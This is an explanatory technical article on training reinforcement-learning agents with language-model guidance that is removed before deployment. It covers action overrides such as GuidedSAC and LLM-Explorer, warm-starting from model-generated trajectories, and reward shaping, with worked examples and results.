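# Training a reinforcement-learning agent with guidance from a language model that is removed before deployment

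## What it means to use a language model only during training

Reinforcement learning is a way of teaching a program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make higher scores more likely. In many tasks, an untrained program almost never does anything that earns a score. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, to steer the program towards sensible attempts. In one version, engineers use the language model only during training and remove it before the program is deployed.

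### An agent that must fetch a box

For example, an agent in a grid of two rooms might have to find a key in the first room, open the locked door to the second, and pick up a box there. The task is much the same in Farama's *Unlock Pickup*, a grid world from a public collection of test environments.

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each step the environment has a state, which includes where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is locked. The agent takes an action, such as turning left, moving forward or picking something up, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. Often the agent receives only a partial view of the state, called an observation. In Farama's *Door Key*, a related task, the observation is a seven-by-seven patch of tiles. The policy is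 the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and π(a|s) denotes the probability that it picks action a in state s.

A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, because picking up the key pays nothing at the time. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

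The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates its effect with γ = 0.99, at which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state by following its policy. Holding the key in front of the door has a higher value than standing empty-handed in a corner, even though neither state gives a reward.

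Many algorithms learn values by nudging each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

where η sets the size of the nudge. Once the agent has fetched the box a few times, value spreads backwards from the box to the door and from the door to the key.

The agent has to fetch the box a first time, however, and that requires exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. It works tolerably when rewards are frequent, but the box task has a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere. Unlock Pickup gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for success and zero for failure. An agent that succeeds in a tenth of the allowed steps receives 0.91. One that finds the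 key and opens the door but then runs out of time receives zero, the same as an agent that makes no progress.

The grid offers seven actions, so if the shortest solution takes 15 steps, a random agent has one chance in 7¹⁵, or about 4.7 trillion, of choosing that exact sequence. Its real odds of success are much better, because longer routes also count and the agent has more than 15 steps. But it must still face the key and pick it up, carry it to the door, face the door and open it, and then find the box, all before time runs out and with no reward along the way to signal progress. If each of three such stages succeeds by luck in one out of 20 episodes (attempts at the task), all three succeed together in about one out of 8,000. If the value estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, the bracket in the update above is also zero, so even a thousand failed episodes leave the estimates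 unchanged.

One remedy is to reward the agent for finding novelty. But Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, point out that a noisy television or the leaves on a tree can supply endless novelty without leading the agent to anything useful. People, by contrast, start a new video game expecting that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies, and they explore much less effectively when an experimenter removes those meanings. Language models have learned a great deal of this sort of knowledge from text, which is the basic reason to think that one could help an agent explore.

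Once a language model starts to intervene, the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms also matters. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from actions from other sources, including human demonstrations. If a language model makes the agent pick up the key, the agent's own policy did not choose that action, so an on-policy algorithm needs a correction or workaround before it can learn from the resulting experience.

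### Two loops

Call the agent in training the learner, and the language model that steers it, or code that the model wrote for the purpose, the guide. Training-only guidance is the design in which the guide acts during training and is absent at runtime. In the box task, one turn of the training loop could run as follows:

1. The environment produces an observation, and a small program turns it into text: a key to the left, a locked door ahead.
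2. The guide receives the text and returns a suggestion, such as picking up the key.
3. The suggestion enters training through some channel. It can override or reweight the learner's next action, set a subgoal, add a bonus to the reward, or arrive as an extra input to the policy.
4. The behaviour policy, which is whatever actually chooses the action and is often a mixture of learner and guide, acts. The environment returns a reward and a new observation.
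5. The learning algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters.

The runtime loop is much shorter than the training loop. The policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment changes. The language-model guide is removed, along with its suggestions, any bonus reward and any text that served only the guide. The value estimates and the update rule are usually removed too, as they are for almost any policy once training ends.

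Designers normally remove the language model before training ends, so that the agent trains without it for a while. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a study of agents that defend computer networks, the guidance stops at episode 64 and the agent continues training on the environment's reward alone.

One can check whether a system fits the definition by listing the inputs its deployed policy needs. Du and colleagues trained two kinds of agents. The "goal-conditioned" agents receive the language model's suggested goals as an input, so they need a source of goals at runtime. The "goal-free" agents never see the suggestions, which affect them only through the reward. In most of the experiments, however, the policy also takes a text caption of the scene, encoded by a small pretrained language encoder that must still run after the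 large model that proposed the goals is removed. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) describes a borderline case, in which the policy takes a hint and a flag for whether a hint is available. An engineer can remove the language model and keep the flag set to "unavailable", but the policy still has the empty input, and it remains unclear how much the policy came to rely on hints during training.

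### Neighbouring designs

The most similar systems keep using the language model after deployment. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies into three classes by how the two kinds of model interact. In the first, reinforcement learning improves a language model. In the second, a language model helps train an agent for a task that is not about language. In the third, the two are trained separately and plan together at runtime. Training-only guidance belongs to the second class, but so do systems where the language model itself represents the policy and therefore can't be removed before deployment. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies language models by role, as information processors, reward designers, decision-makers or generators. A reward designer is easy to remove when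 training ends, but an information processor that translates observations for the policy can be removed only if something else takes over the translation. Loosely coupled models are easier to remove, and *MIRA* (2026) distinguishes models tightly integrated into the decision loop from looser "action guides", which offer candidate actions or prior preferences to support exploration.

Using a language model only during training differs from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset that another policy collected. An offline learner cannot interact with the environment, so it cannot try an action missing from the data and see what happens. An agent guided by a language model does interact with an environment during training, typically a simulator. Its training may be "offline" only in the everyday sense that it finishes before deployment.

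Plain imitation differs from guided reinforcement learning in what the learner optimises. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the learner sees no reward and only learns to reproduce an expert's action in each state. Small errors then carry it into states that the expert never visited, where the copying may be poor. It also cannot discover that the expert was wrong. A guided learner still receives the environment's reward, so if the guide keeps sending it to the wrong corner for the key, it can in principle learn from experience to go elsewhere. Some systems combine the two methods. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a drone-scheduling agent that trains with ordinary reinforcement learning and also learns a language model's high-level decisions through distillation, a form of copying.

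### Why remove the model

The most obvious reason to remove the language model before deployment is speed. Du and Chan's survey of language models in control systems, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), describes physical controllers that run at millisecond rates, with some inner loops running even faster, while a language model revises its decisions over seconds to minutes. The delay also tends to grow during an episode. A standard transformer that conditions on everything it has seen takes time proportional to t to choose its t-th action, so its total time grows with the square of the episode's length. A small policy network that uses only the current observation takes the same time at every step.

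Using the language model only during training also limits its cost, because spending on it ends when training does. If the agent still needed the model after deployment, the cost would continue for as long as the product was in use and would grow with the number of robots or routers running it.

A language model's outputs are also hard to predict. The same prompt can yield different answers, some answers are plausible but wrong, and a call to a remote model can time out. The usual claim is that removing the model before deployment confines these problems to training.

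In safety-critical work, the most important reason to remove the language model before deployment is probably that the remaining system is easier to analyse. Control engineers have decades of tools for proving that a system stays stable, but Du and Chan name the lack of such proofs for systems with a language model in the loop as their field's central open problem. They offer a template for a proof, in which the disturbance to the controller is bounded if the model's error is bounded and the controller responds smoothly to the model's output. However, engineers have no reliable bound on a language model's error. A small fixed network is far easier to analyse, but it comes with no guarantees either, so engineers still have to do the analysis.

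Du and Chan would keep the language model after deployment as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and constraints, with a fast conventional controller underneath and a runtime safety filter on the model's outputs. This arrangement resolves the objection about speed and part of the objection about analysis, but the running cost and the dependence on a remote service remain.

### The case for keeping it

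The stronger challenge to removing the language model is that some models can control a robot without a small policy. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose every motion target for a simulated two-armed robot. It had no robot-specific training, and only simple, non-learned software turned its targets into joint movements. It averaged 22.48% success over 2,100 trials on 42 tasks, higher than all 40 public policies on the benchmark, which were all trained for robot control. The best of those policies averaged 19.34%. In earlier work, GPT-4 had also generated a robot's hand movements directly, but it relied on separate models to detect and outline objects and was tested on only 30 tasks.

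Astra's success rate varied widely by type of task. On open-ended tasks, where the robot must work out from words or pictures what to do, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and no public policy exceeded 5%. On precision tasks it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best policy. It never inserted the tubes in a rack, which one trained policy did in 59% of its attempts. Astra's overall result does not hold for language models in general, since GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% through the same interface. The language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the public policies had not had. Each episode allowed up to 100 model calls, so the full run could use up to 210,000. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real hardware after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable actions, some of which damaged equipment.

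One side experiment comes closer to removing the language model before deployment. For piano playing, which needs a command every twentieth of a second, Astra wrote a controller and improved its code through trials in simulation. The code then played the piano, without Astra choosing each movement.

The case for keeping the language model in deployment is stronger when decisions are slower and the environment changes. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) had language models defend simulated computer networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. A 70-billion-parameter model with fixed weights held the attacker's successful hops between machines to about 1% of steps at all three sizes, while the reinforcement-learning defender needed retraining for each size. Smaller language models performed worse as the networks grew, and using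 a language model only for the high-level plan, with a trained policy underneath, brought limited gains. The study shows that removing the language model sacrifices the ability to handle situations not covered in training, but it compares behaviour in deployment without matching training data or compute, so it does not show which approach uses fewer resources overall.

Removing the language model before deployment looks most attractive for fast, repetitive tasks in surroundings that a simulator captures well, and least attractive where instructions or conditions keep changing. Better models can strengthen the case for removal as well as the case against it. Zhang and colleagues had the impression that Astra interpreted its tasks more reliably than it executed them, and a guide mainly needs to interpret tasks. A model that fails at every grasp can still provide the correct order of steps,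 such as getting the key before going to the door.

### From advice-takers to language-model guides

The idea of giving a learner advice is much older than language models. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, traces it to John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. In the mid-1990s Maclin and Shavlik built a version for reinforcement learning, described in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. An observer watched the learner and occasionally wrote suggestions in a simple programming language. The system inserted them into the network that estimated the value of actions, and further learning refined them. In their follow-up, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), good advice raised the expected reward regardless of when in training it was given. Later researchers replaced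 the human with a trained agent that could give only a limited number of suggestions, and found that the timing of the advice changed its effect. None of these methods had an inexpensive adviser with broad common sense. By 2023 Du and colleagues were prompting a language model with a description of the scene and rewarding the learner for achieving the goals it suggested. Work since then has tried adding hints to the learner's observations and stopping the guidance on a schedule.

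Anyone deciding whether to build or trust such a system needs to know whether the guidance makes learning faster or more stable than training without it. They also need to know what the policy retains from the language model, including mistakes, after the model is removed. Because only the policy runs in deployment, they need evidence that it behaves safely without the language model.

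## Letting the language model choose what the agent tries

A guide can influence training most directly by choosing some of the learner's actions. The reward still comes from the environment, so a bad suggestion wastes steps but doesn't change what counts as success. A good suggestion can lead to a first success that the learner might otherwise have needed thousands of episodes to reach. In the box task, guidance that raises the chance of completing each of the three stages from one in 20 to one in two would produce success in about one episode in eight, instead of one in 8,000.

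The designer also needs a gate that decides when the guide acts. Let g(s) be 1 if the guide intervenes in state s and 0 if it does not, and let u(a|s) be the distribution of actions while it intervenes. The behaviour policy is then

b(a|s) = g(s) u(a|s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a|s)

A softer variant is action masking, in which the language model narrows the set of actions the agent can choose from. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* applies this to network defence.

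Off-policy algorithms suit this channel because they can learn from actions that π would not have chosen. They store past steps in a replay buffer as records (state, action, reward, next state) and sample from it repeatedly, so one guided success can be used in many updates. Most of them learn Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s.

### How much guidance is too much

*ExploRLLM* (Ma, Luijkx and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up letters with a suction gripper and drop them into bowls. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task in advance. At each training step, the program chose the action with probability ε, and otherwise the learner chose it. The program had faults, such as a tendency to grip the letter O at the hole in the middle, where a suction cup has nothing to hold. The team therefore sampled gripping points from the program's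 map of likely spots instead of always using the highest-rated one, which gave the learner a chance to discover the rim.

They varied ε and averaged the training reward over six random seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers):

| Share of steps chosen by the program | One letter, 25,000 steps | All letters, 75,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.03 | −3.22 |
| 10% | 0.74 | −0.73 |
| 20% | 0.79 | −0.42 |
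| 30% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| 70% | −0.29 | −1.71 |
| 90% | −0.52 | −2.51 |
| Program alone, no learning | 0.53 | −1.2 |

A learner that follows the program for 20% to 30% of its steps ends up better than the program, but one that follows it for 70% ends up worse, probably because the buffer then holds too little of the learner's own behaviour for it to learn the results of its own choices. ExploRLLM still needs a vision-language model to locate the objects at runtime, so it does not remove every large model.

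### GuidedSAC step by step

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm popular for continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which is the policy. It also pays the actor a small bonus for staying random, which keeps it exploring. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, add a guide made of two language models and call the result GuidedSAC. One round works as follows:

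1. An advisor model that can read images reviews the learner's latest trajectory, as state data and snapshots, and decides whether the learner needs help.
2. If so, it passes its advice to a coder model, which writes a rule-based policy, a short program that computes an adjustment from the current state.
3. At each guided step the actor proposes an action a, the program returns a residual action Δa, and the environment executes a + Δa. In tasks with discrete actions, where adding makes no sense, the program's action simply replaces the learner's.
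4. The replay buffer records the state, the executed action a + Δa, the reward and the next state.
5. SAC updates critic and actor from a mixture of guided and unguided records.

The advisor runs again after a fixed number of steps, 1,000 in both continuous tasks. All guidance stops after a preset step. Because the program runs locally, training doesn't require a language model call at every step.

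### The convergence theorem and its condition

Ma, Pu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised form of this loop. Let V_b(s) be the return from state s when the mixture of guide and learner stays in control, and V_π(s) the return when the learner acts alone. If V_b(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state, alternating two operations brings the learner to the policy that is optimal when SAC's bonus for randomness is counted.

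The evaluation operation computes the mixture's Q-values by repeating

Q(s,a) ← r + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from b

and each repetition shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ. The improvement operation then shifts the learner towards actions with high Q-values, and the new learner is at least as good as the old mixture. Together with the condition, this gives

V_new(s) ≥ V_b(s) ≥ V_π(s)

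So the learner's value never falls from one round to the next, and since returns are bounded, it approaches a limit. The published proof goes straight from there to optimality, omitting a short step. At the limit the three values are equal, the guide no longer adds anything, and the standard argument for SAC applies. The improvement step also assumes that the learner's network could reproduce the mixture.

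The condition is hard to satisfy because it must hold in every state. In the box task, a guide might find the key quickly but walk in circles in the second room. From the starting square, the mixture would do much better than a novice. But if the learner has begun to pick up boxes, the mixture does worse than the learner from any square near the box, so the condition fails there even while the average return rises.

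Ma, Pu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because the advisor does not have to intervene. Their argument would hold if the gate had access to both values in each state. But the actual gate is a vision-language model that is given recent replays, and once it turns guidance on, guidance stays on for the rest of the episode. It can roughly assess whether an episode went well, which is a much weaker test than the theorem requires.

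A companion result requires only that the guide beat the current learner wherever it intervenes, not that it be optimal. This result is more useful in practice, but its derivation treats the mixture's value as a weighted average of the guide's value and the learner's. That is accurate only if whichever of them controls the next state stays in control from then on. For example, a guide could tip a walking robot into a long stride that the guide would land safely, then hand over to a learner that cannot land it. The robot would fall under the mixture even though the guide alone beats the learner.

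### When the guide would have rescued the agent

The implemented algorithm does not evaluate the mixture at all. Its value network fits

V(s) ≈ E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π

where the logarithm supplies the bonus for randomness. So the critic scores each next state by what the learner would do there, even if the guide was in control when the data came in.

Suppose the learner is at the locked door with the key. Opening the door is worth 0.8 and dropping the key is worth 0. The guide, when present, always opens the door, but the learner drops the key nine times out of ten. Ignoring the randomness bonus, the state is worth 0.8 under the mixture and 0.08 under the learner's policy alone. Suppose the learner can also complete a long detour worth 0.4 by itself. If it is trained on the mixture's values, it heads for the door and collects 0.08 on average once the guide is gone. If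 it is trained on its own values, it prefers the detour until it has learned to open the door.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this choice for any process that alters an agent's actions. They call a value "virtual" if it uses the next action that the policy would pick, and "empirical" if it uses the next action that the environment executes. Virtual values, like ordinary Q-learning, produce a policy that is optimal for a world without overrides, while empirical values produce one that takes future overrides into account. In one of their test grids, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves often replaced its choices. Q-learning and the virtual method drank the whisky, and the empirical method avoided it. If the overrides came from a helpful guide, empirical values would instead draw the learner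 towards places where it used to get help.

GuidedSAC's implementation uses virtual values, which is the right choice for a guide that will be absent at runtime, although its theorem covers the other kind. The implementation needs a different condition. The convergence results of Langlois and Everitt hold for methods that store each value in a table, and only if every action in every state keeps recurring in the data. Random exploration cannot ensure this when the guide overrides the random actions too. If the guide opens the door every time, the buffer holds no record of dropping the key there. The network must then estimate the value of dropping the key from similar situations, and its estimate may be 0.8, which gives the learner no reason to prefer opening the door.

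The designer can switch the guide off in a random share of episodes, and can keep training after guidance ends, so that the learner encounters those states without help and collects the missing records. The buffer must also store the executed action, as GuidedSAC's does. If it instead stored the learner's proposal (drop the key) with the outcome of the guide's action (the door opens), even Q-learning would wrongly learn that dropping the key opens the door.

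### What GuidedSAC achieved

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Using the engine reduces the reward, so an agent trained with plain SAC learns to sit still. SAC with random network distillation, which adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar states, learns to escape after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received guidance between steps 50,000 and 53,000 and earned high rewards immediately. Snapshots of its policy show that the rocking strategy appeared during those 3,000 steps and persisted without guidance through step 100,000.

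Ma, Pu and colleagues also used Mountain Car to test when guidance should start and how long it should last. They turned off the advisor's judgement and set the schedule by hand. Guidance worked better the earlier it started (they tried 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps), and it worked best when it lasted a moderate time (they tried 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps). They argue that the records from a short burst of guidance get diluted in the buffer, while long guidance keeps a competent learner from exploring better routes. Starting early probably helps only where a simple rule works from the first step, as it does here.

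The second continuous task, Humanoid, is much harder. A simulated robot with 17 joints must learn to walk. Guidance ran from step 700,000 to step 800,000, though the paper's list of settings has it ending at step 900,000. The reward rose sharply once guidance began, and GuidedSAC finished above both plain SAC and SAC with the novelty bonus. Early in training, however, GuidedSAC learned more slowly than plain SAC. Ma, Pu and colleagues explain that guidance cannot do much for a robot that has not yet learned to balance. This is plausible in general, but guidance that starts at step 700,000 cannot have slowed the steps before it. Either some guidance acted earlier than the plot indicates or the early gap was chance. It is hard to say which, because the paper does not give the number of repeated runs.

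The guidance apparently affected the gait. Policies trained with plain SAC often learned to support themselves on one leg and take short, rapid hops, while the guided policy ran on two legs with a regular swing. This difference was partly due to the engineers' prompt, which told the advisor to ensure a sinusoidal walking motion in both legs before giving any other advice.

GuidedSAC also earned more reward on four small discrete tasks than three methods that give the agent a bonus for novelty. On two of the tasks, Cliff Walking and Taxi, the coder's first program was already optimal. Those two results show that SAC can quickly learn a solution it is given, but they provide little evidence about whether imperfect guidance helps it find one.

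### Rewriting the odds of random moves

*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model less control over the agent. It builds on DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network. DQN explores by the ε-greedy rule, and when it moves at random, every action is equally likely. LLM-Explorer replaces these equal probabilities with a distribution that the language model updates periodically, by default after every episode.

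The rewriting takes two calls to a language model, GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. The first call receives a description of the task, 100 actions sampled evenly from the last episode and the episode's total reward, and it returns a summary with suggestions. The second turns the summary into a probability for each action or, for continuous actions, an offset for each dimension, which the algorithm adds to the random noise it already uses for exploration. Neither call receives any states, partly because game screens are awkward input for a text model, so the guidance can't depend on the agent's current situation and can only favor certain kinds of action in general.

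The team tested LLM-Explorer with three seeds on each of 15 Atari games, chosen because plain DQN trains stably and earns good rewards on them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 100, the mean rose from 14.27 to 19.59 (37%) and the median from 3.18 to 3.62 (14%). Freeway accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in the mean, and without it the mean improves by 14%. In Freeway, a character has to cross a busy road and can move up, move down or wait. The score there went from 17.75 to 69.71. It makes sense that Freeway benefits most, since moving up is usually right wherever the character stands, and a guide can work that out without seeing the state. Scores improved in 13 of the 15 games, but several remained far below human level. In Alien, for example, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.59.

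A training run on Alien used about 249,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 180,000 of output. Dropping the summary call cut total token use by about half and lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.51. Rewriting the odds after every second episode instead of after each one lowered the score to 0.38, still above plain DQN. The larger GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on all three games where Hao and colleagues compared them. They speculate that the larger model commits too firmly to particular actions. With three seeds and scores this low, the gaps on Alien and Ms. Pac-Man could also be noise.

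Engineers should set a minimum probability for every action. If the language model assigns "drop" zero probability, the learner's random moves will never include it, and the coverage problem from the locked-door example will recur.

### Starting from trajectories that a language model produced

The language model can also give all its guidance before the learner starts acting. Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, have Qwen-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, play ten episodes of a task. They train the learner on records of those episodes for 1,000 update steps, then discard the records and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. They call the method LORO.

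On six small environments with five seeds each, LORO needed between a half and a tenth of the data that the same algorithm needed from scratch, and it reached the optimal policy on four of them. The language model often played poorly, but this didn't matter much because the method assumes only that the model's trajectories pass through enough of the states and actions that an optimal policy would use. This assumption can still hold if the model wastes steps after picking up a key that the task requires, but it fails if the model never picks up the key.

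Ten episodes of random play, or of early play by the learner itself, brought no comparable benefit, so the gain comes from the language model's actions rather than from extra updates alone. On Cart Pole, a balancing task that is easy to learn without help, some amounts of language-model data left the learner worse off than no warm start. Larger language models were not clearly better, although a model with half a billion parameters was useless. The models also had to reason step by step before acting. The team helped them by computing the pendulum's angle in Pendulum and keeping a log of rewards at each visited square in the grid worlds.

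Duong and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for a guarantee on data efficiency, but their software again differs from what the theorem covers, which is an algorithm that mixes old data with new and does no pre-training. In their own experiments, mixing alone did clearly worse than pre-training.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, study the box task itself, Unlock Pickup, and closely related tasks. Their language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes a program that plays the game, rather than choosing each move itself. They run the program, keep the successful episodes and pre-train a DQN on them. The program also guides exploration. The learner follows it with probability ε/2, moves at random with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Since ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the program's share of the steps falls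 from 25% to 2.5%. On the three tasks that involve keys and doors, plain DQN stayed near zero for most of training, while the pre-trained learner improved much earlier.

Copying the program's actions can give a learner early success that doesn't last. When Kadkol and Wong deliberately degraded the advice, the learners began with high returns because they were imitating a fairly good program. Further training then overwrote the imitation before they had learned anything better, and returns fell to near zero between 500,000 and a million steps. After two million steps, most of these learners had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. Anyone who evaluates such a system in its first few hundred thousand steps will greatly overestimate how well it performs later.

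Their remedy is to transfer the program's sense of which states are promising and leave out its choice of actions. They first train a network to imitate the program from the learner's own observations. This step is necessary because the program they used here reads the full state of the grid, which the learner cannot see. They let the imitator play 200 episodes, record the returns it actually gets, and fit a value V(o) for each observation o. Finally they set

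Q(o,a) = V(o) for every action a

The learner then starts with high value estimates for standing at the door with the key and no preference among the actions there. Its returns begin near zero and rise without collapsing, reaching about 0.9 within 500,000 steps for most programs with a single degraded skill.

### Which method suits which learner

If the algorithm is on-policy, the guide should not override actions. Ma, Pu and colleagues show why in an appendix. When the guide controls some of the steps, the correct update for the learner multiplies each step's contribution by

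(1 − g) π(a|s) / b(a|s)

where g is now the probability that the guide intervenes. If the guide is fully in control, the factor is zero and the learner learns nothing from that step. Partial control helps less than one might hope. Suppose the guide acts half the time and picks up the key with probability 0.9, while the learner would do so with probability 0.01. The factor is then 0.005/0.455, so picking up the key counts for about 1% of its normal weight. The learner therefore remains weakest in exactly the states where the guide had to step in. A common fix adds a loss term that makes the learner imitate the guide on those steps. Another leaves the choice of actions to the learner. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for PPO, by nudging the estimates of how much better each action was than average, with an influence that fades as the learner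 outgrows the advice. LORO's results are no evidence for on-policy learners, even though its name and its baseline both use the term, because the algorithms underneath are a variant of DQN and SAC, which are both off-policy. An engineer who is free to choose should probably use an off-policy algorithm here.

For continuous actions, the realistic options are GuidedSAC's residual and LLM-Explorer's offset, and the choice depends on whether the right correction changes from state to state. An offset stays the same for a whole episode, so in Mountain Car it would keep pushing the car one way, but the task requires pushing it back and forth. A residual program can read the car's velocity and change the direction of the push, but a person or model must be able to write the rule. Ma, Pu and colleagues expect little benefit for a robot with 29 joints, where sensible advice about a few joints may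 barely affect the robot's overall movement, or for tasks where the program would have to interpret raw images.

Having the language model write a program once takes the fewest queries, which matters when queries are expensive. Kadkol and Wong needed no corrections for their simplest task and about six for the hardest, though a person had to watch each failure and describe it to the model. GuidedSAC's advisor makes one review per window, or about 100 over Humanoid's 100,000 guided steps. LLM-Explorer makes two calls per episode throughout training. LORO queries the model at every step but only for ten episodes, so Mountain Car, at up to 200 steps per episode, takes at most 2,000 calls. That many calls is practical with a small model running locally, and LORO's approach suits tasks that a language model can play passably but can't write a working program for.

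## Letting the language model shape rewards and losses

The language model can change what the learner optimises instead of choosing its actions. It can add to the reward, add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), or adjust the estimate of how good each action was. These methods suit on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because the learner's own policy still picks the actions. But mistakes can do more damage than bad advice about actions, because a bad reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal, and further training then makes the learner better at it.

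### Paying for what the guide approves of

The simplest version gives the learner a bonus when it reaches a subgoal the language model suggested. ELLM (Du et al., 2023) works this way, so the learner can practise sensible behaviour without a detailed hand-written reward. In the box task, the learner would get one bonus for picking up the key and another for opening the door, and the training software would need to detect both events.

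Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models*, drop the subgoals and have the language model score individual actions. Their method, LMGT, changes one part of the usual off-policy loop:

1. The learner observes the state and picks an action, exploring as it normally would.
2. The environment returns a reward r and the next state.
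3. The language model receives the state and the action, often with the rules of the game in its prompt, and returns a shift δ. In simple tasks δ is +1 for approval, 0 for no opinion and −1 for disapproval.
4. The replay buffer stores r + δ in place of r.

LMGT helped most early in training. On Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a rod, SAC with LMGT was 1,338 points ahead of plain SAC after 1,000 training steps but only 6.5 points ahead after 10,000. In a simulated recommendation system, the lead fell from 23% after 50 episodes to 2% after 5,000. All these scores count only the reward from the environment, not the reward from the language model.

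The benefit also depended on the guide. In Blackjack, a 7-billion-parameter model gave no improvement, while a 30-billion-parameter model raised the average reward after 10,000 steps from 0.32 to 0.45. When the guide had to read the cards from a screenshot, the learner did about as well as it did without guidance. In Housekeep, where a simulated robot tidies a house, LMGT beat ELLM when ELLM relied on learned descriptions of the scene, and roughly matched it when ELLM received the simulator's true state. A poor description of the scene seems to do as much harm as a poorly chosen bonus.

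The most striking results are the hardest to interpret. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, LMGT scored 12,366 after 35 billion frames, against 9,049 for a strong novelty bonus and 2,687 for the same algorithm without either addition. But LMGT calls the language model at every step, and Deng and colleagues report using a single GPU. Even if the agent acted only once every four frames and the GPU processed a thousand queries per second, the scoring alone would take more than three months. The runs must have differed from this description, perhaps by reusing scores.

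LMGT has no schedule for withdrawing the scores. Deng and colleagues defend the method by citing the principle that shifting the reward is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. That is true of a constant shift. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, so the ranking of actions stays the same. LMGT's shift varies with the action, so it can change the ranking. The shifts also accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a learner that earns approval at every step can collect almost 100 in discounted reward, compared with at most 1 for fetching the box. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of how the scores affect learning.

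### Extra reward that cancels out

Potential-based shaping is a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. The designer, or a language model, gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

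[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount. For example, γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second. Only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their order does not change. The same sum from any later state gives

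Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

The box task shows how shaping with a potential differs from an ordinary bonus. Suppose the task takes three moves, fetching the box gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The guide assigns a potential of 0 to the start, 0.5 to holding the key and 0.8 to having the door open. The ordinary bonus is 0.5 each time the learner picks up the key.

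| Move | Environment's reward | Potential-based extra | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Open the door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0 |
| Take the box | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0 |
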